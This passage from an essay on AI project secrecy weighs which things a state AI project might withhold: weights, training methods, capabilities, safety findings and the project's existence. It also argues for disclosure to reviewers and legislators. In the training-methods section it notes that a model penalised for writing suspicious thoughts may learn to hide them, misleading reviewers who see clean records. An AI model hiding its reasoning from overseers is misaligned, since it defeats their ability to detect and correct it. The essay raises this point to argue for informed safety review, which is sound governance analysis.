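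Digi24's *Bomba atomică nu este un model pentru guvernarea IA*, which summarizes an article in *Foreign Affairs*, notes that officials can track and count the material for a bomb, while anyone who gets hold of an AI model can copy it. A guard can notice that a container of uranium is missing, but a thief can copy model weights without removing the original.

### Five things a project can keep secret

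Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, asked which aspects of AI research should be open and which closed. This is more useful than asking whether a whole project should be secret, because the harms and benefits of secrecy depend greatly on what is kept secret.

#### Model weights

The case for secrecy is strongest for model weights, given what a thief could do with them. Keeping them secret also harms safety, because it stops researchers everywhere from studying the model in ways its developer never thought of. But a project can avoid much of that harm by letting reviewers work with the weights on site. Publication can't be undone, so a project that is unsure should keep its weights secret.

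#### Training methods

Methods are the secrets that would help a competitor catch up, and Bostrom's worry about racing applies most directly to them. They are also harder to contain than weights, so keeping them secret will probably delay competitors by months rather than decades.

A state AI project seems justified in keeping its training methods secret from rivals, but not from outside safety reviewers, who need to know them. If a project punished its model for writing down suspicious thoughts, the model might learn to hide those thoughts, and a reviewer who did not know about the training would be too easily reassured by clean records. The project could tell the public that it had trained its model this way without explaining how.

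#### Capabilities

The evidence on secrecy is most evenly balanced for capabilities. Publishing exact scores could push rivals to cut precautions in a close and decisive race. But when the race is less decisive, hiding scores could lead a rival to overestimate the project and rush unnecessarily, as the United States did with Soviet missiles.

Citizens and legislators also need to know roughly what an AI can do to decide what limits to put on it. A project could tell the public in broad terms that its model had passed a dangerous threshold and keep detailed scores secret for a while. It should tell the responsible congressional committees immediately. Broad disclosure would help rivals somewhat, but their spies are likely to tell them the same thing before most Americans learn it.

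#### Safety findings

Most safety findings should be public. A laboratory that learns how to stop models from falsifying their records benefits when its rivals learn this too, because a disaster at a rival could harm everyone. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* argues that the secrecy of a military program would prevent the open research needed to solve hard technical problems. That seems right for alignment, because nobody yet has a reliable solution and a useful idea might come from a student with no security clearance.

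A working method for defeating a model's safeguards is an obvious exception. Other findings help with both safety and speed. For example, a better way to make a model follow instructions also makes it a better product or weapon. Officials could delay releasing both kinds of finding, but they should have to justify each delay, since managers will be tempted to put embarrassing results in the same category.

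#### The project's existence

Hiding a whole project is the hardest kind of secrecy to justify. Foreign governments would probably notice how much electricity a large AI project used, as Harris and Harris pointed out. If its researchers stopped publishing, that would be another clue, as it was for Flerov.

Concealment can sometimes work against a rival with poor intelligence-gathering, and it might delay a race. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that South Africa built nuclear weapons in secret during the 1970s and 1980s without setting off a race. But a secret AI project would also be hidden from the legislators, auditors and scientists who might ask for a safety review. The Manhattan Project's leaders put avoiding political oversight ahead of preventing espionage, according to *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, and Kokotajlo observes that Stalin ended up knowing more about the bomb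 than Congress did.
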